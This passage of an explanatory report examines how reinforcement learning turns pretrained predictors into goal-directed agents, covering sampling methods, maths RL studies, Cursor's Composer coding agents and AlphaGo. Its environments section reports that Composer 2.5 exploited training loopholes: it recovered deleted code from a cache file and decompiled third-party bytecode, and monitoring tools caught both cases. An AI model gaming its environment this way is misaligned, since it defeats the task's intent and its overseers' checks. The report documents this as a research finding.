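Akgül and colleagues call this "sparse policy selection" and contrast it with learning new capabilities. In a 670-token solution, 1% of the tokens is about seven. If the base model gave the trained model's choice at each of those tokens a probability of one quarter, it would make all seven choices about once in 16,000 attempts. A trained model can therefore differ from its base at very few tokens and still produce whole solutions that the base model would rarely write. The base model's chance of reaching the right answer can be much higher than one in 16,000, because other routes may also lead to it.

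### Most of the gain without a full RL run

If good solutions are already probable under the base model, better sampling should find them without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, draw answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability under that model. An answer twice as likely as another then becomes 16 times as likely. In the reweighting formula from the first section, this is equivalent to using the model's log-probability as the reward, because p0 · exp(3 · log p0) is p0 to the fourth power.

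Developers often sharpen a model's output by lowering its sampling temperature, which raises the probability of each next token to a power. This is simpler than raising the probability of whole answers to a power, but it can give different results. Suppose a solution can open in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a single answer. The second has a probability of 0.6 and leads to three answers, each with a probability of 0.2. Squaring token probabilities favours the second opening, because 0.6² is larger than 0.4². Squaring the probabilities of whole answers favours the first, because 0.4² is 0.16, while three times 0.2² is 0.12. Karan and Du argue that sharpening whole answers helps with reasoning because it avoids steps that look promising but lead only to weak continuations.

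There are too many possible answers to calculate these probabilities exactly, so Karan and Du use an approximate method called Metropolis–Hastings. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The software picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and randomly chooses between the old and new versions, with odds that favour the more probable one. It repeats this ten times, then moves on to the next block. No step uses a reward or a correct answer.

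| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 (%) | HumanEval, programming (%) | GPQA, graduate-level science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling (Karan and Du) | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| After GRPO on maths problems | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH-500, power sampling achieved 87% of the gain from RL, and lowering the temperature, which requires no extra computation, achieved 67%. Power sampling also kept the variety that RL loses, and its pass@k at high k matched the base model's. However, it generated about nine times as many tokens per answer, and this extra computation is needed with every use. Like random rewards, it only strengthens outputs that are already probable under the model.

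Akgül and colleagues tried to make training cheaper instead. They sampled 20 answers from the base model for each of 150 maths problems and kept 50 problems that had both correct and wrong answers. They then trained a small adapter on the resulting 1,000 answers. At high-entropy positions, the training raised the probability of tokens from correct answers and lowered the probability of tokens from wrong ones. At all other positions, a penalty kept the model close to the base model.

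With Qwen2.5-7B, this method cost about $5 and raised the average score on six maths tests from 35.1% to 47.2%. Two published RL runs on the same base model reached 41.0% and 48.5%, at an estimated $600 and $6,300. The method scores the model's own attempts against known answers and uses the same group-relative advantage as GRPO, although the researchers describe it as free of RL. Unlike GRPO, it does not repeatedly generate new attempts during training.

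The largest saving they report is less certain. A $25 run on Qwen2.5-32B slightly beat a published RL model whose training they estimate cost $103,000. But the RL model scored only 6.7% on AIME 2024 in their tests, below the 12.1% of a 7-billion-parameter model from the same project, so the evaluation may have understated its ability. The results with smaller models are better evidence that a few thousand attempts can replace most of a maths RL run when the base model already succeeds some of the time.

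### When a correct answer is a lucky guess

One objection to results at high k is that a base model could catch up by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 of these, and the trained model to 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning. Among the hardest of the rest, the base model had a sound solution to five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model to four of six. The curves also crossed in programming, where they point out that guessing a program that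 passes every test is nearly impossible.

Even careful readers can miss an answer that is right by luck. The paper prints two AIME solutions by the base model as examples of correct reasoning. In one, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924, which is 100 too low. It then adds 437 and twice 234 and gets 805, also 100 too low. The method is sound, but the model reaches the right answer, 73, only because the two errors cancel when it subtracts one sum from the other.

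In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. They used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to grade the reasoning and confirmed by hand that its grades were reliable. On this measure, an RL-trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher than its base model at every k up to 1,024. They also cite another group's RL-trained model that still outscored its base at high k on recent programming problems, where guessing is hard.

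They explain why rewarding answers alone can improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to a right answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, and p the share of attempts with sound reasoning. In a large group, the average GRPO advantage is

(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound reasoning and −p(α − β)/σ for unsound reasoning,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose α is 0.9, β is 0.1 and p is 0.2. Then sound attempts have an average advantage of about +1.5 and unsound ones about −0.4, so training favours sound reasoning although the reward never depends on it directly. If guessing works as well as reasoning, α equals β and the effect disappears.

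This result weakens the claim that RL reduces what a model can do, because some of the base model's apparent coverage consists of flawed solutions. It is weaker evidence that RL creates reasoning from nothing, because training in the formula raises the share of sound attempts, and if p is zero there are none to reinforce. The result also depends on a judge that may score the long, explicit reasoning RL tends to produce more highly.

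### Prolonged training and tasks the base model never solved

The best-known counterexample is ProRL (2025), which applied RL for unusually long on many kinds of task. Its central claim is that the trained model solved some tasks on which the starting model failed every attempt. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) cites it as evidence that RL can produce large gains on synthetic reasoning tasks that base models handle badly.

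*Scaling Up RL*, a separate Nvidia report by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way on 136,000 problems in maths, programming, science, logic and instruction following. The training took about 16,000 H100 GPU-hours, roughly a sixth of what DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, which has 25 times as many active parameters. Progress stalled or reversed several times, and the team restarted it by replacing the reference model in the KL penalty with a recent copy of the policy. The final model gained about 15 points in maths and 14 in programming, but 55 on logic puzzles.

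The gain on puzzles fits the idea that RL adds most where earlier training left the most room for improvement. But part of the gain came from formatting, because the starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of marker and so failed even simple arithmetic puzzles. On harder puzzles, training often made no meaningful progress, which the team attributes to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge. The starting model was also far from a pure predictor, since DeepSeek had already fine-tuned it on solutions from R1.

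A base model that fails every sampled attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it. After 1,024 straight failures, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. An RL run can make millions of attempts, and at that rate it would succeed many times. When a base model appears never to solve a problem, the reason is often only that researchers sampled it far less than RL did.

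### Real gains at the edge of competence

To find out when RL adds ability, Zhang and colleagues controlled everything their models were trained on. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of synthetic word problems, such as calculating the number of animals in a zoo from a chain of facts. The pretraining problems required 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. The researchers then trained the models with RL on problems of various lengths. Because they had generated every problem, they could require every step to be correct, not just the answer, so lucky guesses didn't count.

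On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. The models already solved nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts, much as Qwen does on familiar maths tests. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations also raised pass@128 on longer problems, by up to 42 points. The base model solved some of these training problems, but not reliably. The training even helped on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved in 128 attempts.

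Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL adds ability when pretraining has covered the task only thinly and the training problems lie at the "edge of competence", where the model usually fails but sometimes succeeds. These conditions can explain much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues mostly tested kinds of maths and programming that are common in pretraining data, while the strongest gains at high k come from synthetic tasks that are rare in it.

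A second experiment tested how little pretraining coverage of a setting RL needs. The researchers pretrained models on problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, such as a zoo, and added varying amounts of two-operation problems from a second setting, such as a school. They then applied RL to both settings. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, RL failed to extend the longer reasoning to it. At 1%, the models learned to solve problems there with up to 20 operations. The models were thousands of times smaller than current ones and were trained only on these problems, so the result doesn't establish 1% as a general threshold. The broader finding, that a small amount of simple material in pretraining can determine whether RL works, is more likely to hold.

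### Whole solutions matter more than their parts

A model might be able to perform every step of a task and still never complete it. Qu (2026) tested this in *Primitives and Paths* with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Qu taught three small language models each operation separately until they performed both almost perfectly, then tested them on sequences of two to four steps that mixed the two. None of the models solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts per problem.

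Qu then gave some copies of each model 100 or 300 worked examples of mixed sequences and trained every copy with the same GRPO procedure, rewarding only fully correct solutions. The table shows pass@1 before and after RL.

| Mixed examples before RL | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | Gemma-3-1B (%) | Qwen2.5-1.5B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| 100 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
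| 300 | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

Without examples, both Qwen models learned nothing from RL, although they had mastered every part of the task. With a hundred examples, RL produced large gains.

Gemma appears to be an exception, because it went from no successes on the test problems to nearly 50% without any examples. But Qu found in the training records that before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Its success rate may have been as low as one in 21,000 attempts, which was still enough for RL to build on. A pass@64 test on 150 problems had not detected any successes.

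Mastering each part separately was not strictly necessary either. Qu taught other copies only the first operation, then gave them 300 mixed examples. These copies still failed almost every test of the second operation alone, but they completed 0.1% to 0.5% of whole sequences, and RL raised that to 17% to 40%. In these experiments, whether complete solutions ever appeared before RL predicted whether it would succeed. Qu acknowledges that the results do not show that measuring the parts adds predictive power.

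### What a base model needs for a little RL to suffice

A small amount of RL is enough when the base model already completes the whole task often enough that the attempts sampled during training include successes on at least some problems. Those successes must also come mostly from methods that work in general, and there must be a way to distinguish them from failures. A base model can know the relevant facts and steps without meeting these conditions.

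When none of a model's attempts fully succeeds, a developer can provide demonstrations, as Qu did, or reward partial progress. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* compares rewards on a single AIME problem that a 7-billion-parameter model solved in 3.9% of attempts. RL raised this to 10% when it rewarded only the final answer, and to 92% when it also gave credit for five intermediate steps. At 3.9% per attempt, the original model would already have solved the problem at least once in about 92% of sets of 64 attempts. The experiment is therefore better evidence that partial credit makes elicitation faster than that the model learned something beyond what the base model could do, as the paper presents it. Partial credit also required someone who knew the solution well enough to choose the steps. In a copy of the model trained to avoid the correct answer, it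 improved the intermediate steps, but the final success rate stayed at zero.

A developer can estimate how close a model is to this point before releasing it. Sampling 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens for each of 100 tasks takes 100 million tokens. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, that is about 7 × 10^18 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of its training compute. If some answers succeed, RL can probably train the model to do those tasks with little compute. If none succeed, that is only limited reassurance, because a better prompt, a few hundred demonstrations or a longer search might still produce successes.

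Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks that a model completes in a single reply, with models of at most 32 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues suggest that the limits they observed may come partly from the single-reply setup, since a model that acts over many turns and sees the results can gain experience that its pretraining data did not contain.

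## Tool-using agents: from a few hundred GPU-hours to more than pretraining

An agent that repairs software acts, reads the result and acts again, sometimes hundreds of times, before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. RL for such tasks has become compute-intensive, though one research group trained small agents in about 200 GPU-hours each. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, says it used about three times as much compute to train one agent as had been used to train the model that agent started from.

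### One reward for hundreds of actions

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) writes an agent's policy as

π(aᵢ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁)

where x is the task, each a is an action containing one or more tool calls, and each y is what the tools returned. The model samples an action, software carries it out, and the result joins the text that the model reads before its next action. When the attempt ends, Cursor scores the code for correctness, brevity and good engineering practice. InstructGPT and R1-Zero trained on episodes that ended with the first reply, so they never saw a y.

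The model receives only one score per attempt, and RL has to use it to adjust every action. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* notes that attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. In its example, a model calls a tool that does not exist, reads the error message and goes on to make hundreds of valid calls. The mistake hardly affects the final reward, so RL does little to correct it. If the attempt succeeds, simple outcome-based RL makes the mistake slightly more probable, along with everything else the model did.

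Small mistakes also keep hurting performance because the model keeps rereading them. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) measured this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The researchers paused an agent partway through a task and inserted failed actions and error messages into its record, without changing the simulated house or the number of actions it had left. Three inserted failures lowered its success rate by 8 to 9 points. Neutral text of the same length lowered it by about 6 points, so most of the drop came from the longer record and the rest from the errors themselves.

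Developers have found ways to give the model more guidance. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, where the model had made a mistake, and recorded how the hint changed the model's next-token probabilities. Cursor then trained the model to make the same choice without the hint. Composer 2 learned to summarise its own work when the record grew too long. Cursor applied the final reward to these summaries too, which made summaries that lost vital information less likely.

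### Environments and the machines that run them

R1-Zero practised on questions with known answers. An agent needs an environment, which consists of software it can act on and a way to check the outcome. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a market for these environments. A working imitation of a commercial website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI bought hundreds of them to train a browsing agent. That comes to several million dollars, although a developer can reuse the sites for later models.

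Coding environments can come from public records of past work. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a project that began with 450,000 proposed changes to open-source programs. Its software installed each program and ran the tests that came with the change. A task qualified only if at least one test failed before the change, every failing test passed afterwards, and no other test broke. About 21,000 tasks, fewer than one in twenty, met these conditions. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the same kind of source to train its V3.2 model.

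Each attempt then needs a computer to work on. Cursor gives every attempt its own virtual machine with a browser, and can start more than 500 of these machines a second. One cluster manages hundreds of thousands of them. They run on CPUs, so GPU-hours don't include them.

Environments also contain loopholes. To make new tasks for Composer 2.5, Cursor had an agent delete a feature from a working program, then rewarded the model for rebuilding it. In one case, the model recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third party's programming interface. Cursor caught both with monitoring tools. During Composer 2's training, it also had to add rewards to discourage odd habits, such as writing long chains of reasoning in code comments.

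### A household agent for 180 GPU-hours

A modest agent can still be very cheap to train. Wang and colleagues ran RL on ALFWorld with four A800 GPUs for about 45 hours, or 180 GPU-hours. A second set of runs, on maths problems the model could tackle by writing and running Python, took about 50 hours on four GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, each run would cost $400 or less.

Training started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-8B. The paper calls these base models, but Alibaba had already trained both to follow instructions, so the GPU-hours cover only the last part of turning a pure predictor into a goal-directed policy.

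| Model and task | Before RL (%) | RL on success alone (%) | RL on success and valid actions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, household chores | 17.9 | 17.8 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, household chores | 31.4 | 31.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths with Python | 47.9 | 50.4 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths with Python | 51.3 | 55.1 | 58.4 |

The household agents did not measurably improve when rewarded only for success, even though the larger one already completed almost a third of its tasks. The larger agent's training run had 23 steps, each with 64 tasks and 16 attempts per task, for a total of about 24,000 attempts. R1-Zero made more than 200 times as many, so a longer run might have helped.

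The successful method gave each attempt a second score, the share of its tool calls that the environment could carry out. Wang and colleagues calculated advantages for this score and for success separately within each group of attempts, then averaged the two with a chosen weight. When all 16 attempts at a task fail, success alone provides no training signal for GRPO, but the second score still favours the attempts with fewer invalid actions. In three repeats with the 8-billion-parameter model, the household score stayed between 40.8% and 42.1%, so the gain over success-only RL is unlikely to be noise.

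A few hundred dollars of training improved the 8-billion-parameter model in this one environment, but it still failed 59% of the simulated chores, which limits its usefulness. It slightly outscored Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 39.3%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached 76.4% through general ability, without any training on these chores.

### Agents with five million parameters

In *ZeroHero*, Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026) did not use a large predictor. They built language models of 5, 10 and 50 million parameters with random initial weights and trained a separate one for each of three environments. Crafter is a survival game with 22 achievements. In WebShop, the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a request, and in Alfworld-Dialogue, it has to ask for the missing part of a household instruction.

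Sorokin and colleagues ran a much larger model in each environment, kept its successful attempts, and trained small models to predict what it had written at each decision. After training on 42,579 decisions, the 10-million-parameter shopping agent completed 56.8% of its tasks, and a model five times larger did barely better. The household agent needed more examples. Its 10-million-parameter version solved 7.5% of tasks after training on 8,020 decisions and 67.2% after about 63,000.

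Two of the agents then outperformed their teachers after RL. In Crafter, a 5-million-parameter agent passed the teacher's average of 12 achievements after 4 to 6 million game steps and finished at 14.3, though these figures come from the training games. The household agent beat its teacher on tasks it had not seen. The shopping agent finished at 67.2%, slightly below its teacher's 70%.

These results separate goal-directedness from intelligence more clearly than any experiment with a large model. A network about 200,000 times smaller than the one Cursor trained can pursue an objective over many steps and request missing information, but only in one small environment and only after learning from a capable model. The teacher for the shopping task had itself been trained with RL on that task, so the total compute includes the teacher's RL training.

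### The growth of RL at the leading developers

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training until around September 2024. Developers then found ways to train reasoning models that made extra post-training at least as useful as extra pretraining. Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer match a model's performance with a tenth of the pretraining.

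Post-training can rise as a share of pretraining because pretraining has shrunk. Epoch compares a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training to one that reaches the same level with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Post-training goes from 1% of pretraining to 10%, although the developer spends no more on it. Epoch thinks something similar happened with GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less total compute than GPT-4.5 by putting more post-training into a smaller model.

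RL compute has also risen in absolute terms. The Information reported that xAI used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4, released in July 2025, as for Grok 3. A chart in xAI's launch video suggested that Grok 4's RL used roughly as much compute as its pretraining. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could increase RL compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, RL that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match pretraining in eight months. Each further increase would then multiply total training compute, so Epoch expected the pace to last little more than a year.

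Other developers scaled up RL more slowly. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described spending on RL as generally small next to pretraining. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel estimated that Alibaba's post-training used around 5% as much compute as its pretraining, and that the figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably below 5% at launch. These are outside estimates, but they suggest that a competitive model did not require an RL budget as large as xAI's.

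### Cursor's agent and Moonshot's weights

Composer 2, which Cursor released in March 2026, is the closest public parallel to an outsider making an agent from someone else's model. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. Cursor did not mention this at launch, but confirmed it after users noticed references to Kimi (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, 2026). Moonshot described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership (quoted in Willison, 2026).

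Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, wrote in a post reproduced by Dataconomy that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's training. Cursor therefore used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had used on the base. Cursor first continued pretraining on a large dataset made up mostly of code, then did a short stage of supervised fine-tuning, and then ran RL on coding tasks. Robinson did not say how much of Cursor's compute went to RL.

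| Model | When | Post-training relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical language model | before late 2024 | about 1% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | at launch | probably under 5% | Kourabi and Patel's estimate |
| Alibaba's Qwen models | January 2026 | about 5% | Kourabi and Patel's estimate |
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | about 300%, including continued pretraining | Cursor's statement |

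For its successor, Composer 2.5, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) attributes 85% of the compute to Cursor, which would be nearly six times the base model's share. That figure is much weaker evidence than Robinson's statement because it does not appear in the text of Cursor's announcement.

Kimi K2.5 was already an agent when Cursor started training it, as its scores show, so making it act did not require three times the original compute. CursorBench is Cursor's private test, drawn from its engineers' real work, while the other two tests are public.

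| Model | CursorBench (%) | SWE-bench Multilingual (%) | Terminal-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Kimi K2.5, as Moonshot reported | – | 73.0 | 50.8 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4, run by Cursor | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

SWE-bench Multilingual tests repairs to isolated faults, and the median repair changes no more than ten lines. On that test, Kimi K2.5 in Moonshot's own scaffold did almost as well as Composer 2. The training made far more difference on CursorBench, where the median task changes 181 lines and the instructions are short and vague. In one example, the agent gets a two-sentence complaint and a set of server logs, and the real cause is a fault in another program.

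Cursor built that test and trained Composer 2 in the software used to run the test, which gives the model an advantage over the others. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 scored 14 points higher than Kimi did in Cursor's own run, which suggests that the improvement is real but smaller on other tests.

The continued pretraining seems to have prepared the model for RL. Cursor tested this by giving copies of a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then the same fine-tuning and RL. The better a copy predicted code beforehand, the more reward it received after RL. This result agrees with the theory in *The Coverage Principle* that better prediction makes successful outputs easier to find.

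Cursor also found that RL improved the best of several attempts as well as the average attempt, and concluded that RL was doing more than reweighting solutions the model could already produce. Yue and colleagues had suspected that the limits they found in maths might not hold for agents that act over many turns, and this result supports that suspicion. Cursor kept making its training set harder, so the result also fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that RL adds ability on tasks a model only sometimes completes.

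### Ord's argument that RL is inefficient

One explanation for these large budgets is that models learn very little per unit of compute from RL on long tasks, as Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay on RL. Late in pretraining, a model gains about 3 bits from each token, while a pass-or-fail attempt gives at most one bit. For a reasoning problem that takes 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that tasks at the limit of what OpenAI's o3 model could do, which took people about an hour and a half, needed around a million output tokens. RL on such tasks would provide about a millionth as much information per operation as pretraining.

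An attempt provides at most one bit, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 0.5%, failure is so predictable that an attempt provides only 0.045 bits on average. As agents take on longer tasks, each attempt takes more compute but still produces only one pass-or-fail result.

Ord acknowledges that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, that developers can raise them by scoring partial success, and that some bits are worth far more than others. The maths model that RL improved by adjusting only 26 bytes strengthens the last objection, since selecting a behaviour that a predictor already has does not take many bits.

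Ord argues that RL succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in depth. DeepMind's early RL systems surpassed people at Go or individual Atari games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. If this also holds for language models, an agent trained to write software would improve less at other kinds of work, and each new kind would need its own environments. Cursor's decision to specialise Composer entirely in coding is consistent with this, though it was also a commercial choice.

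Ord also argues that RL mostly helps by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so whoever runs the model pays for the gain again with every task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises this argument and replies to it. Ord's figures come from OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model. Letting the model write 100 times as much raised its score on the AIME maths contest from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic scale, the second slope is roughly half the first, so matching a hundredfold increase in output would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL.

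Epoch agrees that much of the gain comes with longer outputs, but disputes that they will stay expensive. In April 2025, a small OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. By December, GPT-5.2 did it with about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Epoch estimates very roughly that the cost of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold per year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Epoch adds that smaller models trained to imitate larger ones may look better on benchmarks than they are in use.

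Epoch also considers the 10,000-fold figure fragile. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and the slopes were estimated from only a few points. In one comparison at much smaller scale, an improved RL method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. RL also lets models complete some tasks that they previously could not complete with any amount of extra output, and a comparison of slopes on AIME does not capture that.

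Results since then give little support to Ord's pessimism. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its combined index of benchmarks rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speed-up coincided with the turn to RL, but that doesn't prove RL caused it. RL may be inefficient per operation and still be worth spending heavily on, as long as it improves performance on the tasks that customers pay for.

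### Usable agents and leading agents

Cursor's contribution was about 9 × 10^24 operations if Kimi K2.5 took about as much compute to pretrain as DeepSeek-V3, which has a similar number of active parameters. At DeepSeek's efficiency and price per GPU-hour, that is about 8 million GPU-hours and $16 million. Both figures were probably higher, because RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. Even 8 million GPU-hours is about 40,000 times what one household agent took to train and about 80 times what DeepSeek used for R1-Zero's RL.

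Most of that extra compute went into making Cursor's agent better at long, ambiguous tasks, where it came close to the best commercial models. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents. A company that only wanted an agent to fix small, well-described faults could have used Kimi K2.5 as Moonshot released it, with a suitable scaffold. If a capable model is weak at a particular kind of work, a few dozen demonstrations, as in the LIMI experiment, or a few hundred GPU-hours of RL can improve it.

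Developing a leading agent also takes more compute than its final training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* examined the accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that most of their research compute went to other work, such as experiments. A developer that copies a published method can skip some of those experiments, but Epoch found only mixed evidence that followers spend proportionally less on them.

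Building a leading agent costs more as competitors improve. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and by May 2026 it was preparing a much larger model, trained from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, which Cursor (2026) said gave it access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs. Meanwhile, a usable agent gets cheaper, because buyers need to do less training of their own as open-weight models improve, and the cost of running those models falls.

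### How strongly agents pursue their goals

Scores on coding tests depend on ability as well as goal-directedness, so a very capable agent that makes little effort could outscore a weak one that tries hard. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) criticises earlier measures, including one that MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024, for equating goal-directedness with performance. It defines goal-directedness instead as a model's willingness to use its capabilities in pursuit of a given goal.

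To measure this, the study tests a model on the parts of a task, then on the whole. Suppose a model can do each of two independent parts 90% of the time. If it used these abilities fully, it should complete the combined task about 81% of the time. If it manages only 50%, the shortfall counts as a lack of goal-directedness. The tasks required models to gather information, make a mental effort and carry out a plan. Most models fell short of what their abilities allowed, and each model's results were consistent across tasks.

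The method assumes that a model that can do the parts can also combine them. Qu's models had almost mastered two operations on strings of digits but failed to combine them until worked examples and RL taught them how. Before that training, they would have looked unwilling on this measure, so some of the shortfall may reflect missing skill.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to separate the two by altering an agent's surroundings. Changes that left the task equally hard had little effect on the agent's behaviour, and it coped well with instrumental goals, which matter only as steps towards something else. Harder tasks disrupted it, as did irrelevant features that resembled a goal. The study also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to test whether they could read information about the goal from the network's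 internal activity before and after the agent reasoned. Such probes could eventually detect a goal that an agent fails to reach, which a performance test would miss.

By these measures, language-model agents pursue their goals imperfectly and can be distracted. Companies still sell them for work that changes hundreds of lines of code, so an agent can be useful or dangerous well before it is fully goal-directed.

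## AlphaGo, Minecraft and robot video: predictors that do not model text

A predictor trained on physical or biological data might contain much less goal-directed behaviour than one trained on human text, and the small amounts of RL that were enough for language models might then be too little. Three systems help test this because their predictors learned from data other than text: Go moves, video of people playing Minecraft, and a million hours of general video.

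### AlphaGo: from likely moves to winning moves

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-sized board. Its developers first trained a network to predict the next move in 160,000 games between strong human players. The network assigns a probability to every legal move. On positions outside its training set, its top choice matched the human move 57% of the time. Training took about three weeks on 50 GPUs.

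Playing the moves this network predicts is enough to turn it into a policy. But it was trained to predict the moves people would make, including their mistakes, rather than the moves most likely to win.

The researchers then copied its weights into a second network, which played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less so. This stage covered 1.28 million games and took one day on 50 GPUs. The second network won more than 80% of its games against the first.

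The RL took about 1,200 GPU-hours, just under 5% of the 25,200 used to train the network on prediction. On the paper's rating scale, a player who wins 79% of games is about one amateur rank stronger than the opponent. The day of self-play therefore made the network slightly more than one rank stronger, and most of its skill came from predicting human moves.

The finished program did not simply play the second network's moves. It used tree search, which explores possible continuations from the current position. At each step, the search follows the move a with the highest value of

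Q(s,a) + u(s,a), where u(s,a) is proportional to P(s,a) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here Q is the average result of the continuations explored so far, P is the probability a policy network assigns to the move in position s, and N is the number of times the search has tried that move. After nine tries, a move with a probability of 40% gets the same bonus, u, as an untried move with a probability of 4%.

AlphaGo's search worked better when the prior move probabilities (P) came from the network trained to predict human moves than when they came from the network trained further with RL, although the RL network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while RL favors the single best one. Yue and colleagues found a similar loss of variety in language models after RL.

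The second network was still useful because its games provided data for a third, the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. The value network trained for a week on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. Self-play RL and value network training together took eight days on 50 GPUs, or 38% of the time spent training the predictor. This excludes the compute for generating the 30 million games.

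### Minecraft: imitation first, then a diamond pickaxe

Web video shows what happened in a game but not which keys the player pressed. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, solved this problem for Minecraft, where players gather materials and craft them into tools. They paid contractors to play while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They then trained a network to infer each action from the frames before and after it.

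This labelling network trained on 1,962 hours of play and identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy. Later tests showed little benefit from training it on more than about 100 hours. The researchers used it to label about 70,000 hours of web video, then trained a second network to predict the player's next action from past frames alone.

Without any RL, the resulting model chopped down trees and occasionally built a crafting table, which players need for most tools. It built 0.19 tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors.

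The researchers then used RL to train the model to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a task that usually takes skilled players more than twenty. The model earned rewards for the items needed along the way, such as logs, stone and iron. The outcome depended heavily on which model RL started from.

| Starting point for RL | Result |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost no reward, and the agent never learned to collect logs reliably |
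| Model trained on web video | Mined iron ore and built furnaces, but failed to smelt iron |
| The same model, fine-tuned on videos of the early game | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
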